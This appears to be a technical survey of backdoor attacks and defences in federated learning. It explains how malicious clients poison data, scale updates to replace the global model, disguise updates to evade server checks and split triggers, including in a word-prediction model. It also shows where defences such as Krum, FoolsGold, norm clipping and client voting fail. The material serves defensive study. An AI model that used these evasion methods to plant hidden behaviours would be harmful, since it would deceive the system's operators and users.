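# Backdoor defences in federated learning that rely on client participation and need no hyperparameter tuning

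## Federated learning, backdoors and what the two requirements mean

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate parties hold, without collecting the data in one place. The parties, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends only the result to a central server, which combines the results into a shared global model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) with phones in mind. For example, a phone keyboard can learn to predict the next word without anyone uploading their messages.

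The server sees neither the data nor the training, so a malicious client can send back whatever it likes. It can use this to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that gives the attacker's chosen output on certain inputs and leaves everything else normal. Some defences enlist the honest clients, and some aim to work without settings that a person must first tune. These properties are separate and each comes in degrees, so a defence can have much of one and little of the other. No established family of methods is named for the combination.

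### One round of training

At the start of a round the server picks $n$ of the $N$ clients at random and sends them the current global model $G^t$. Client $i$ trains it for a few passes over its own data (local epochs), arrives at a local model $L_i$, and returns the difference $U_i = L_i - G^t$, its client update. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the global model. Under federated averaging (FedAvg), the rule that McMahan and colleagues proposed, clients with more data count for more. If client $i$ holds $d_i$ examples,

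$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{d_i}{d_1 + \dots + d_n}\, U_i .$$

A real model has up to millions of weights or more, and the server does this sum for each. Take a single weight that stands at 0.50, and three clients:

| Client | Examples | Weight after local training | Update | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.60 | +0.10 | 0.1 |
| B | 300 | 0.54 | +0.04 | 0.3 |
| C | 600 | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0.6 |

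The weighted average of the updates is 0.010 + 0.012 − 0.030 = −0.008, and the weight moves to 0.492.

The server cannot check how much data clients say they hold. If A claims 9,100 examples instead of 100, its share rises to 0.91 and the weight jumps to about 0.589, close to A's own value. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, uses a version of FedAvg that prevents this by giving every client the share $1/n$. In the example, that puts the weight at 0.53. *BackFed* also reports that published work is split between the two versions. With equal shares, a malicious client can still send a much larger update, which is the idea behind the model replacement attack.

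Some papers add a global learning rate $\lambda$. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) writes the new model as $G^t + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum U_i$, which is the plain average when $\lambda = N/n$. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) kept the rate at 1 with 100 clients and 10 per round, so each round moved its image model a tenth as far as plain averaging would have.

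The share of clients that the server samples varies widely. The same authors' word-prediction experiment drew 100 of 83,293 Reddit users per round, and Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, envisaged about 10,000 of 10 million phones. A small sample can contain a malicious majority even when malicious clients are rare overall, so an "honest majority" needs to be qualified as either per round or across all clients.

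### Backdoors and how to measure them

A backdoor's trigger is the input feature that activates it. An artificial trigger is something the attacker adds, such as a patch of pixels in the corner of an image. A semantic trigger is already present in the input, so the attacker doesn't have to alter it. Using CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, Bagdasaryan and colleagues made their model label cars as birds if the cars were green, had racing stripes, or stood in front of a striped wall. In their word-prediction model, the trigger was the beginning of a sentence, which the model completed with a word the attacker had chosen.

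Two numbers describe the outcome. Let $f$ be the model, $D$ a clean test set, $X^*$ a set of inputs that carry the trigger and $y_t$ the attacker's target label. Then

$$\text{main-task accuracy} = \frac{|\{(x,y)\in D : f(x)=y\}|}{|D|}, \qquad \text{backdoor accuracy} = \frac{|\{x\in X^* : f(x)=y_t\}|}{|X^*|}.$$

A model that classifies 9,200 of 10,000 clean images correctly and labels 180 of 200 green cars as birds has a main-task accuracy of 92% and a backdoor accuracy of 90%. The attacker wants both numbers high. Many papers use the term "attack success rate" for backdoor accuracy, and the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) treats the two terms as equivalent. Authors often also report the backdoor's lifespan, usually the number of rounds that backdoor accuracy stays above 50% after the attack stops.

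Backdoor accuracy can be above zero even when the model has no backdoor. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried ordinary data poisoning with a pixel trigger, the attack failed completely but still scored 10%, because a tenth of the test images were birds, the target class. Dao and colleagues tested IBA, an attack that optimises its trigger against the current model, and measured up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before the attacker had poisoned anything, because the trigger alone fooled the clean model. That part of the score should not count against a defence that filters updates.

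Andreina and colleagues point out that the defender cannot compute backdoor accuracy during training, because only the attacker knows $X^*$. Defences therefore have to rely on indirect signs.

### Why a bad update is hard to spot

An unusual update is not a reliable sign of an attack in federated learning, because honest updates also differ from one another. Data is IID (independent and identically distributed) when every example is drawn independently from the same distribution. Client data is usually non-IID. For example, one person photographs birds and another photographs cars, and neither collection resembles the population's. In the three-client example above, C pulled the weight down while A and B pulled it up, but C may be an honest client with different data, and it has more data than A and B combined.

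*FLARE* (2025) describes the same failure in published defences, where rules that treat outliers as attackers can penalise honest clients who hold rare data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues go further, arguing that the server should accept unusual models because learning from unusual data is the reason for using federated learning. When honest updates vary widely, malicious ones are harder to detect.

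Researchers usually simulate non-IID data by dividing a standard dataset with a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of proportions. In *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019) drew each client's class proportions as $q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$, where $p$ is the overall class mix. Each client holds a single class as $\alpha$ approaches zero, and the clients' mixes converge to $p$ as $\alpha$ grows without limit. Dao and colleagues found $\alpha$ values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in the backdoor literature, so the class mix can vary between clients much more in one "non-IID" test than in another.

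The same value of $\alpha$ can describe different splits in different papers. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) uses $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha\cdot\mathbf{1})$, which multiplies $\alpha$ by a vector of ones, while Hsu and colleagues multiply it by class proportions that sum to one. With ten equally common classes, $\alpha = 0.5$ in the first notation is equivalent to $\alpha = 5$ in the second.

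Secure aggregation hides bad updates more thoroughly because it deliberately hides every individual update. A raw update can reveal private data. In a keyboard model, for example, a weight tied to one word may change only if the user typed that word. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore designed a protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. Each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

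In hundredths, the three updates are 10, 4 and −5, and the arithmetic is modulo 100, so −5 becomes 95. A and B share the mask 37, A and C share 81, and B and C share 22. The first client in each pair adds the mask and the second subtracts it. A sends 10 + 37 + 81, which is 28 modulo 100. B sends 4 − 37 + 22, or 89, and C sends 95 − 81 − 22, or 92. Each number looks random on its own, but the three add up to 209, which is 9 modulo 100, the same total as 10 + 4 − 5. Dividing by three gives the same equal-share average as before. Real updates are not integers, so clients round them first; *DisAgg* (2026) reports negligible loss from this. The full protocol also lets the remaining clients correct the sum when up to a third drop out.

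The server cannot tell from the 9 alone whether a client sent something strange, let alone which one. Any defence that inspects individual updates must give up this protection or find a substitute. The *BackFed* benchmark assumes a trustworthy server that sees each client's update directly.

### Two ways of relying on clients

A client-participation defence can use the clients as judges, or it can change how they train.

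*BaFFLe* is a clear example of a defence in which clients judge the model. After each round, the server sends the new global model to a fresh set of validating clients, ten in the experiments. Each client tests the model on its own data and votes on whether to accept it, and the server discards the model if enough clients object. Malicious clients can vote too, so the server has to choose how many objections are needed to discard a model.

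In a weaker form of the same reliance, clients do nothing extra. The server compares their updates with one another and uses the agreement among most of them as its standard for honest behaviour. According to *Adversarially Guided Stateful Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Deep Learning* (2024), most existing defences start this way, by measuring how similar the updates are and clustering them. This is participation only in a loose sense, but the standard still depends on the honest clients, and it is wrong if they disagree among themselves or attackers outnumber them.

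Honest clients can also help by changing their own local training, or by adding noise to what they send, so that the global model resists a backdoor or loses it sooner. Dao and colleagues call these methods client-side defences and list FL-WBC, FLIP and local differential privacy among them. Such methods are a small part of what researchers routinely test. Only one of the 17 defences that *BackFed* implements is client-side.

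Defences that use votes on the global model or changes to local training can work with secure aggregation, because the server does not need to see individual updates. Defences that compare updates need that access unless they add further cryptography or special hardware.

### Three tests of hyperparameter independence

"No hyperparameter tuning" is ambiguous, because a defended system has two kinds of setting. One kind is the training hyperparameters: the learning rate, the batch size, the number of local epochs, momentum (how much past steps carry over into the next) and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). These have to be chosen whether or not the system has a defence. Hsu and colleagues found that learning rates across about two orders of magnitude gave good accuracy when clients held similar data, but that good accuracy required careful tuning when the data was skewed and few clients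 took part in each round.

Defence parameters are the constants inside the defence, such as a rejection threshold, the number of votes needed to discard a model, or an assumed number of attackers. A defence can work without these, but it still needs a learning rate, which may affect how effective the defence appears.

A defence is hyperparameter-independent to the extent that it contains no constant tuned to the dataset, needs no advance knowledge of the number of attackers, and produces results that hold when the training hyperparameters change.

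*BaFFLe* shows that a setting that works on one dataset can fail on another. Its validating clients compare the new model with a window of recently accepted ones, and Andreina and colleagues tried windows of 10, 20 and 30. On CIFAR-10, a window of 10 caught nearly every attack, while 30 missed up to 60% of them in one configuration. On FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, 10 missed every attack and 30 caught almost all. A window of 20 caught every attack on both datasets, but they found this by testing it on both, and a third dataset would need new tests.

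Authors sometimes avoid visible tuning by taking a constant from statistics, but it is still a constant that someone chose. Suppose the server rejects any update whose size is more than three standard deviations above the round's mean. The mean and standard deviation are computed from the data, but the three is fixed in advance. Among $n$ numbers, none can be more than $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$ sample standard deviations from their mean, because an extreme value also increases the standard deviation. For ten clients this limit is 2.85, so the rule would never reject an update, however large. For 100 clients the limit is 9.9, and the rule might work well. A constant that stays the same across many datasets and client numbers deserves more trust than one reset for each experiment, so this test is also a matter of degree.

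Knowing the number of attackers is a common hidden requirement. Krum, an early robust aggregation rule, scores each update by its squared distances to its nearest neighbours and keeps the update with the lowest score. According to *FedGreed* (2025), Krum counts $N-f-2$ neighbours when there are $N$ updates, where $f$ is the expected maximum number of malicious clients. Its extension Multi-Krum, which keeps several updates, also needs $f$. When Dao and colleagues gave Multi-Krum the number of malicious updates in each round, which no real server knows, it became the best detector in their comparison, with precision and recall above 80%.

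Voting schemes raise the same question. If three of ten validating clients may be malicious, and all the honest ones judge correctly, the server must require at least four objections to reject a model, so that the malicious clients cannot block a good one, and at most seven, so that they cannot save a bad one. Assuming only an honest majority is less demanding because it sets one limit in advance and needs no estimate of the number of malicious clients. A defence that makes only this assumption passes the no-tuning requirement here, with the limit stated.

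Authors most easily overlook the test on training hyperparameters, because those settings seem unrelated to security. In *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, Lachnit and Karame (2025) ran an attack called Chameleon with no defence in place. Raising the honest clients' learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 lowered the highest backdoor accuracy the attack could reach by about 52 percentage points. A defence with no constants of its own could therefore still owe its good results to the learning rate used in its tests.

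## How malicious clients plant a backdoor, and why server checks fell short, 2016–2020

The simplest way for a malicious client to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, in which it changes its data and then trains normally. It adds the trigger to some examples, gives them the target label, and leaves the rest correct. Bagdasaryan and colleagues put 20 backdoor images into each training batch of 64. The clean images protect performance on the main task. In the team's pixel-pattern test, a model trained on too few clean images labelled most inputs as birds.

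Averaging dilutes the malicious client's update. Suppose ten clients count equally in the average and a model weight starts at 0.50. The malicious client's training moves it to 0.80, an update of +0.30, while the nine honest updates sum to −0.02. The average update is +0.028, so the weight moves only to 0.528. A backdoor needs many weights to shift together, and a tenth of the shift is rarely enough. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, one round of data poisoning by one client did not plant a backdoor. Over repeated rounds on CIFAR-10, an attacker using data poisoning had to control 20% of the clients to match a stronger attack that used 1%.

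How much averaging helps depends on what data the honest clients hold. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) trained a digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding a single digit, then added malicious clients that held 1s labelled as 7s. One malicious client caused the model to misclassify 35.9% of 1s as 7s, and two raised this to 96.2%. Only one honest client held 1s, so two attackers outweighed it, and the other nine honest clients made little difference. This attack used wrong labels without a trigger, but averaging also does little to weaken a backdoor when few honest clients have data that contradicts it.

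### Model replacement

A client can also alter the update itself, which is model poisoning. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' version, model replacement, follows from the averaging formula. Suppose client $n$ is malicious and wants the next global model to equal a backdoored model $X$. With equal shares, it needs

$$X = G^t + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad U_n = n(X-G^t) - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} U_i \;\approx\; n(X-G^t).$$

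The approximation holds when the honest updates are near zero or cancel out, as they do once the model has almost converged. With ten clients, the attacker multiplies its update by ten, and averaging divides it by ten again. In the example above, it sends +3.00 instead of +0.30. The average update is then 0.298 and the weight becomes 0.798, almost exactly the attacker's target.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) had already proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that one participant can force any weighted sum of updates to any value, provided its own weight is not zero. Their attacker knows what everyone else sends, but model replacement works without that knowledge when the model is near convergence.

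The factor depends on the averaging rule. For averaging that weights clients by how much data they have, *Attack of the Tails* (2020) gives the factor as the round's total number of examples divided by the attacker's own. With a global learning rate $\lambda$, the factor is $N/\lambda$. This was 100 in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image experiment, although only ten clients took part in each round. Smaller factors only partly replaced the model but still gave high backdoor accuracy.

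In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' early attack, one malicious client took backdoor accuracy to almost 100% in a single round and left main-task accuracy unchanged. Later tests were less favourable to the attacker. In *Curse or Redemption?* (2021), enlarging the malicious weights five or ten times raised backdoor accuracy only slightly and lowered main-task accuracy. Some of the early attack's strength probably came from the way the data was split, because only the attacker had images with the backdoor feature. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), Sun, Kairouz and colleagues let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted inputs. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round, and the attack weakened once malicious clients made up less than 1% of the total.

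### Hiding the update and splitting the trigger

A greatly enlarged update stands out by its size. Constrain-and-scale, also from Bagdasaryan and colleagues, makes the poisoned model look ordinary by adding a term to the attacker's training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}} .$$

The first term is the error on clean and triggered examples. The second measures how anomalous the model is by the server's check, for instance its distance from the current global model. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much backdoor strength the attacker gives up for concealment. The method assumes the attacker knows the server's check, and it works because honest updates on non-IID data already vary widely. Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, describe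 most federated backdoor attacks as variants of this scheme, with one term each for clean accuracy, the backdoor and closeness to the global model.

In 2020, Xie and colleagues introduced the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), in which the attacker divides one trigger into parts, such as four short bars, and each malicious client trains on its own part. At test time the attacker presents the whole trigger, as *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024) describes. DBA also enlarges the malicious updates, according to *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023). Xie and colleagues reported that DBA was stronger, longer-lasting and harder to detect than having one attacker use the full trigger.

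The original DBA experiment compared four attackers with one. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, added a control in which all four attackers used the full trigger, and made 875 training runs. Adding attackers raised backdoor accuracy by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the configuration. Splitting the trigger among the same number of attackers, with equal tuning, changed it by between −16.5 and +18.5 points, and helped most when the parts were in the corners of the image. In their rerun of a version of the original experiment, four clients with a split trigger retained 8.5 points more backdoor accuracy than a single attacker a hundred rounds after the attack, while four with the full trigger retained 22.8 points more. Most of DBA's reported advantage therefore came from having more attackers.

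The split still matters for testing defences. In Lian and colleagues' split-trigger models, the best single part achieved a median of 86% of the full trigger's success, so a defence that suppresses the full trigger might leave the parts working. They checked 15 papers that used DBA as a test, and none had looked for this.

### Why backdoors fade

After the attacker stops, honest clients keep training on data that does not reinforce the backdoor, and their updates gradually change the weights that carry it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted the same backdoor at different points in a 10,000-round run of their word-prediction model. Backdoors planted very early disappeared quickly, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to last. In early training, all clients are learning the same common patterns, so their updates add up to a large change that overwrites the backdoor. Later updates reflect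 what is particular to each client's data and mostly cancel out. The replacement formula also suggests that early on, the global model does not reach $X$ in the first place, because the sum of honest updates that the attacker ignores is far from zero.

Backdoors also fade sooner when they resemble honest data. The green-car backdoor was less durable than the striped-wall one, perhaps because green cars look more like the cars in honest clients' data. In the word-prediction model, 94% of the weights were word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words. Clients update only the embeddings of words in their own text, so few of them change the weights that a rare trigger sentence depends on. Training settings also affect how long a backdoor lasts, since honest clients with a higher learning rate change the model more each round. Lachnit and Karame later measured how much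 this changes an attack's apparent strength.

These effects make it important to measure persistence only after the last malicious update. Of the 19 studies of coordinated attacks that Lian and colleagues reviewed, 12 reported no period of purely honest training.

### Krum

Krum predates these attacks. Blanchard and colleagues designed it for distributed training in which some machines fail or send arbitrary values. Its score for each update is

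$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \lVert U_i - U_j \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\mathcal{N}_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates nearest to $U_i$, and the lowest score wins. Far-away updates have to stay out of the sum. Otherwise some attackers could send huge values that drag the overall mean away, and another could send exactly that mean and win.

Krum takes the assumed number of attackers, $f$, as a parameter, and its proof requires $2f+2<n$. The proof also assumes that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution centred on the true gradient, the direction training should follow, and that their spread is small compared with the gradient's length. Non-IID data breaks the first assumption. The second becomes harder to satisfy as the model converges and the gradient shrinks, which is when model replacement works best. *Fall of Empires* (2019) constructed cases in which the expected value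 of Krum's chosen update pointed against the true gradient.

Krum can pick a malicious update even when the server sets $f$ correctly. In an example with a single weight, five honest clients send −8, −4, 1, 5 and 9 (in hundredths), and two malicious clients both send 2. With $f=2$, each score uses three neighbours. A malicious update scores 0 + 1 + 9 = 10, while the best honest update, the 1, scores 1 + 1 + 16 = 18, so Krum picks a malicious one. A middling value is harmless for one weight, but an update with millions of weights can lie close to the others and still carry a backdoor.

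In an experiment in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), Krum chose the update from the one malicious client among ten in 26 of 40 rounds. The attacker barely had to enlarge its update, because Krum applies the chosen update without averaging it with others. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that an attacker controlling a tiny fraction of 1,000 clients could get Krum to choose a malicious update with high probability.

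Multi-Krum had a similar problem. Even when Fung and colleagues gave it the exact number of attackers, it removed honest clients, whose updates differed more from one another than the attackers' did. Each honest client held data from only one class, an extreme split that may explain why Multi-Krum did worse in their tests than in the later *BackFed* comparison.

### FoolsGold

Fung and colleagues' own defence, FoolsGold, looks for updates that are too similar. It targets sybils, which are many client identities under one attacker's control. Sybils all train towards the same backdoor, while honest clients with different data pull in different directions. The server adds up each client's past updates into a total $H_i$ and computes the cosine similarity of every pair, which is 1 for totals that point the same way and 0 for totals at right angles. Leaving out a correction that protects honest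 clients, each client's influence is

$$\alpha_i = 1 - \max_{j \neq i} \cos(H_i, H_j).$$

The server then rescales these values so that the most distinctive client keeps full influence, and applies another function to push them towards 0 or 1.

FoolsGold doesn't need to know how many clients are attackers, and it doesn't need most clients to be honest. In a test on handwritten digits, it stopped 990 sybils when there were only ten honest clients. However, each class must appear in the data of at least one honest client.

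FoolsGold still has constants to set. A confidence parameter $\kappa$ controls how strongly its final step pushes each client's learning rate towards 0 or 1. Fung and colleagues left $\kappa$ at 1 throughout, but their convergence analysis ties it to how the data differs between clients. Another constant determines which model weights are compared. When all of them were compared, sybils could add noise that made their updates look different but cancelled in the sum, and the attack succeeded. Comparing fewer than 10% of the weights defeated this attack, but at 1% main-task accuracy began to suffer.

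Differences between clients' data damage Krum but help FoolsGold, which has more trouble when honest clients hold similar data, because they can look like sybils. Fung and colleagues reported attack rates below 1% even when every client drew on all classes. But Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020), in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, found that backdoor accuracy under FoolsGold reached 100% on IID clothing images (Fashion-MNIST) and 98.5% on non-IID handwritten digits. They attributed this to similar honest data, which led FoolsGold to give every client nearly the same influence. In the digit test, each client also took part only about five times in 500 rounds, so the server had short histories to compare.

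FoolsGold did worst against a lone attacker, which has no partner to resemble. Fung and colleagues suggested adding Multi-Krum with $f=1$, but this again requires assuming a number of attackers. An adaptive attacker can also monitor how similar its own sybils' updates are and send poisoned ones only when similarity is low. This attack remained possible at the strictest threshold they discuss, but it took at least ten sybils for every honest client with opposing data. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out that the pairwise comparisons also require a lot of computation, which grows with the square of the number of clients.

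### Norm clipping with noise

Sun and colleagues limited how far any client could move the model. The norm of an update is its overall length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The server shrinks every update longer than a bound $M$, averages the results and adds a little Gaussian noise:

$$U_i' = \frac{U_i}{\max(1, \lVert U_i\rVert / M)} .$$

With $M=3$, an update of norm 30 shrinks to a tenth of its size, and one of norm 2 passes unchanged.

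The defence has two parameters, the norm bound $M$ and the amount of noise. Sun and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows $M$ and so trains a backdoor small enough to stay within the bound after it is scaled up. With 30 clients per round and $M=3$, the backdoor could have a norm of at most 0.1 before scaling. When one attacker took part in every round, this bound stopped the attack with almost no loss on the main task. A bound of 5 did not, although adding noise helped. Honest updates mostly had norms below 2, so the margin between a bound that worked and one that failed was narrow. Sun and colleagues gave no method for choosing either parameter and called this an open problem.

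Other researchers chose very different bounds. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the defence on text and found that much of the backdoor remained. Ozdayi and colleagues measured the norms of honest clients' updates, then tried several bounds at or below them.

| Test | Data | Bound $M$ | Backdoor accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
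| Sun and colleagues | Handwritten digits | 3 | Attack mitigated |
| *Local and Central Differential Privacy* | Reddit comments, three backdoors | 10 | About 60–70% |
| *Local and Central Differential Privacy* | Sentiment140 | 15 | About 43% |
| Ozdayi and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | 4, with noise | 100% |
| Ozdayi and colleagues | Handwritten digits, non-IID | 0.5, with noise | 99.2% |

The attacks differ, so the rows cannot be used to rank the bounds. On the two digit datasets, the looser bound worked and the tighter one failed, probably because of differences between the attackers. Clipping removes the benefit of enlarging an update, which Sun and colleagues' single attacker per round relied on. In Ozdayi and colleagues' tests, 10% of the clients were malicious and none enlarged their updates, so clipping had little to remove. Bagdasaryan and colleagues likewise found that their attack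 survived clipping when attackers made up at least 5% of a 1,000-client round, and that bounds and noise strict enough to stop it also damaged performance on the main task.

Some backdoors need only a small change to the model. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) placed one in the embeddings of rare words. The tightest bound that preserved clean performance barely changed the final backdoor accuracy.

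A fixed clipping bound may not suit the whole of training, even on one dataset. *FTA* (2023) reports that the norms of honest updates fluctuate when training starts from scratch. Its version of norm clipping recomputes the bound each round as the average update norm, excluding the largest and smallest updates. This weakened earlier attacks but had less effect on FTA's own attack, which needs a much smaller update. Hand-set bounds still remained common. *DOPA* (2025), for example, tested its attack against bounds of 1.0 and 0.1.

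### The robust learning rate

Ozdayi and colleagues' defence ignores size and counts directions. For each weight $j$, the server adds up the signs of the updates, +1 for each client that wants the weight to rise and −1 for each that wants it to fall. It then sets the learning rate it applies to that weight:

$$\eta_j = \begin{cases} \eta & \text{if } \left|\sum_i \operatorname{sgn}(U_{i,j})\right| \ge \theta,\\ -\eta & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

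With ten clients and $\theta = 4$, eight votes up and two down give 6, which is above $\theta$, so the weight follows the average. Six up and four down give 2, which is below $\theta$, so the weight moves against the average. The reversal is meant to counter backdoors, which need some weights to move in directions that only the attackers want. Agreement on those weights is low, so reversing them pushes the model away from the backdoor.

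In the original tests, backdoor accuracy fell from 100% to 0% on Fashion-MNIST, while main-task accuracy fell from 93.4% to 92.9%. On the non-IID digits, backdoor accuracy also fell to 0%, but main-task accuracy dropped from 98.5% to about 95%. Ozdayi and colleagues report that the rule also worked against a trigger split across four of 40 clients.

The best value for the defence threshold $\theta$ depends heavily on the setting. It has to exceed the number of malicious clients in a round, yet be low enough for honest clients to reach. Ozdayi and colleagues used 4, 7 and 8 on three datasets, and 12, 16 and 20 when they raised the malicious share on Fashion-MNIST to 20%, 30% and 40%. They chose values by weighing backdoor prevention against lost accuracy, but a real server cannot measure how well it prevents backdoors.

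Random sampling of clients makes $\theta$ harder to choose. The digit experiment drew about 34 clients per round with 10% malicious overall, so a round had three attackers on average. About one round in twenty would have seven or more by chance, and $\theta$ was set to 7 in that test. The right $\theta$ also depended on when the defence was switched on. When Ozdayi and colleagues switched it on late in training with $\theta=7$, backdoor accuracy fell from 99% to 2% and then climbed back to 45%. With $\theta=8$, backdoor accuracy ended at 1.4% and main-task accuracy at 93.4%.

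When clients' data is non-IID, honest clients also disagree about many weights, so disagreement is not a reliable sign of an attack. The rule then reverses what these clients have learned. Fang and Chen found that, even with no attacker present, main-task accuracy fell from 71.7% to 65.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 37.8% to 33.2% on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder image dataset.

Ozdayi and colleagues argued that an attacker who imitated the signs of honest clients' updates would weaken its own backdoor. They tested only one evasion, a crude one in which the attacker negates its training objective, and backdoor accuracy was 3% or less. Fang and Chen later designed an attack that flips the signs of about 1% of the weights. It chooses the weights that matter least to the main task, where honest clients' updates are less likely to share a sign.

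### Inspection and secure aggregation

As published, all four rules need the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Fung and colleagues assumed that the system does not use secure aggregation. Krum exposes even more because it makes one client's model the next global model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues warned that others could partly reconstruct that client's data from the model.

Asking clients to clip their own updates does not solve this, because a malicious client can skip the step. Sun and colleagues pointed to range proofs, a cryptographic method that would let a client prove its update is within the bound without revealing the update. Making these proofs efficient enough was still a research problem in 2019.

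The robust learning rate comes closest to being compatible with secure aggregation. It needs only the sum of the updates and the sum of their signs, and secure aggregation could in principle compute both. But a client could then report signs that do not match its update, or send 50 in place of a sign, so the server would again need proofs. Only the noise is straightforward, because the server can add it to the summed updates.

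Giving up secure aggregation would not guarantee detection either. Lian and colleagues describe coordinated attacks that defeat checks on individual updates by shrinking or rotating each malicious update while controlling their sum. A check on the resulting global model is less vulnerable to these attacks, but it requires suitable data. The server usually has little, so *BaFFLe* has the clients run the check.

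## Clients vote on the global model, 2020–2021

Two schemes from 2019 had already moved the check to the clients. *Shielding Collaborative Learning* (Zhao, Hu et al., 2019) has the server split each round's updates at random into groups and average each group into a "sub-model". The server sends each sub-model to a few clients whose updates are not in it, and they test it on their own data and report the classes it gets wrong. In the paper's overhead example, 50 updates form ten sub-models, and each goes to three clients. One objection halves a sub-model's weight in the final average, and the server drops the sub-model once half its testers object.

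Small groups also expose enlarged updates. If an attacker multiplies its update by 50 to survive averaging over 50 clients, a group of five divides it by only five, so the sub-model overshoots tenfold and makes obvious mistakes. But the scheme has several constants, and its success depends heavily on at least one of them, the penalty. With the penalty at 0.5, a single objection cut backdoor accuracy to about 15%, but at 0.75 the attack still worked. The server also handles individual updates, so the scheme as published is incompatible with secure aggregation.

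Möllering's master's thesis, *Thwarting Semantic Backdoor Attacks in Privacy Preserving Federated Learning*, from a 2019 internship at NEC Laboratories Europe, had clients test the global model. Each selected client added up the changes in per-class error since the previous round and objected if the total was more than two standard deviations from the mean of the last ten rounds. Three objections out of ten were enough to reject the model. On CIFAR-10, this caught 80% of attacks and rejected 8% of clean models. With a threshold of three standard deviations, it caught 5.5% of attacks. The thesis left other vote counts and adaptive attackers to later work.

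BaFFLe (Backdoor detection via Feedback-based Federated Learning) takes up both. Möllering and the thesis's two NEC supervisors are among its four authors.

### From error rates to a vote

In each round, the server sends $n$ randomly chosen validating clients the new global model and the $\ell+1$ models it most recently accepted, where $\ell$ is the look-back window. Each client returns 1 if the new model looks suspicious and 0 if not. If at least $q$ clients (the quorum) return 1, the server goes back to the previous model.

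The test rests on a side effect of backdoors. Validating clients don't know the trigger and may hold no images that contain it, but a model that has learned to call some cars birds is likely to make more mistakes on ordinary cars too. For each class $y$, the client therefore measures two errors of a model $f$ on its dataset $D$. One, $s_y(f)$, is the share of $D$ that belongs to class $y$ and that $f$ misclassifies. The other, $t_y(f)$, is the share of $D$ that $f$ wrongly assigns to class $y$. The step from one model $f$ to the next model $f'$ then gives a list of changes,

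$$v(f,f') = \big(s_y(f)-s_y(f'),\; t_y(f)-t_y(f')\big)_{y},$$

which has 20 entries when there are ten classes.

For example, suppose a client has 200 images. The last accepted model misclassified four of the car images, and the new one misclassifies ten, labelling the additional six as birds. The entry for true cars is 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03, and the entry for images wrongly predicted as birds also falls by 0.03. If the new model corrects six mistakes in other classes, its overall accuracy is unchanged, so a check on accuracy alone would not detect the change.

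Whether −0.03 is unusual depends on how much the errors normally fluctuate. To judge this, the client treats each list of changes as a point in space and computes its local outlier factor (LOF), a standard measure that compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. Let $N_k(A)$ be the $k$ nearest neighbours of point $A$, and $r_k(B)$ the distance from $B$ to its own $k$-th nearest neighbour. Then

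$$\delta_k(A) = \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{B\in N_k(A)} \max\{\lVert A-B\rVert,\, r_k(B)\}\right)^{-1}, \qquad \mathrm{LOF}_k(A) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{B\in N_k(A)}\frac{\delta_k(B)}{\delta_k(A)} .$$

The quantity $\delta_k$ is a local density. A LOF near 1 means that the point is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a larger value means that it is more isolated. Suppose earlier changes lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, a new one lies at 7, and $k=2$. The new point's LOF is 3.0. If the earlier changes lie at 0, 4, 8 and 12 and the new one at 16, its LOF is only 1.33, although it is again 4 away from its nearest neighbour. The same jump can therefore be less suspicious when training is noisy.

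Andreina and colleagues set $k$ to half of $\ell$. The client objects if the new model's LOF is above the average LOF of the most recent quarter of accepted changes. With $\ell=20$, the client uses ten neighbours and averages five scores.

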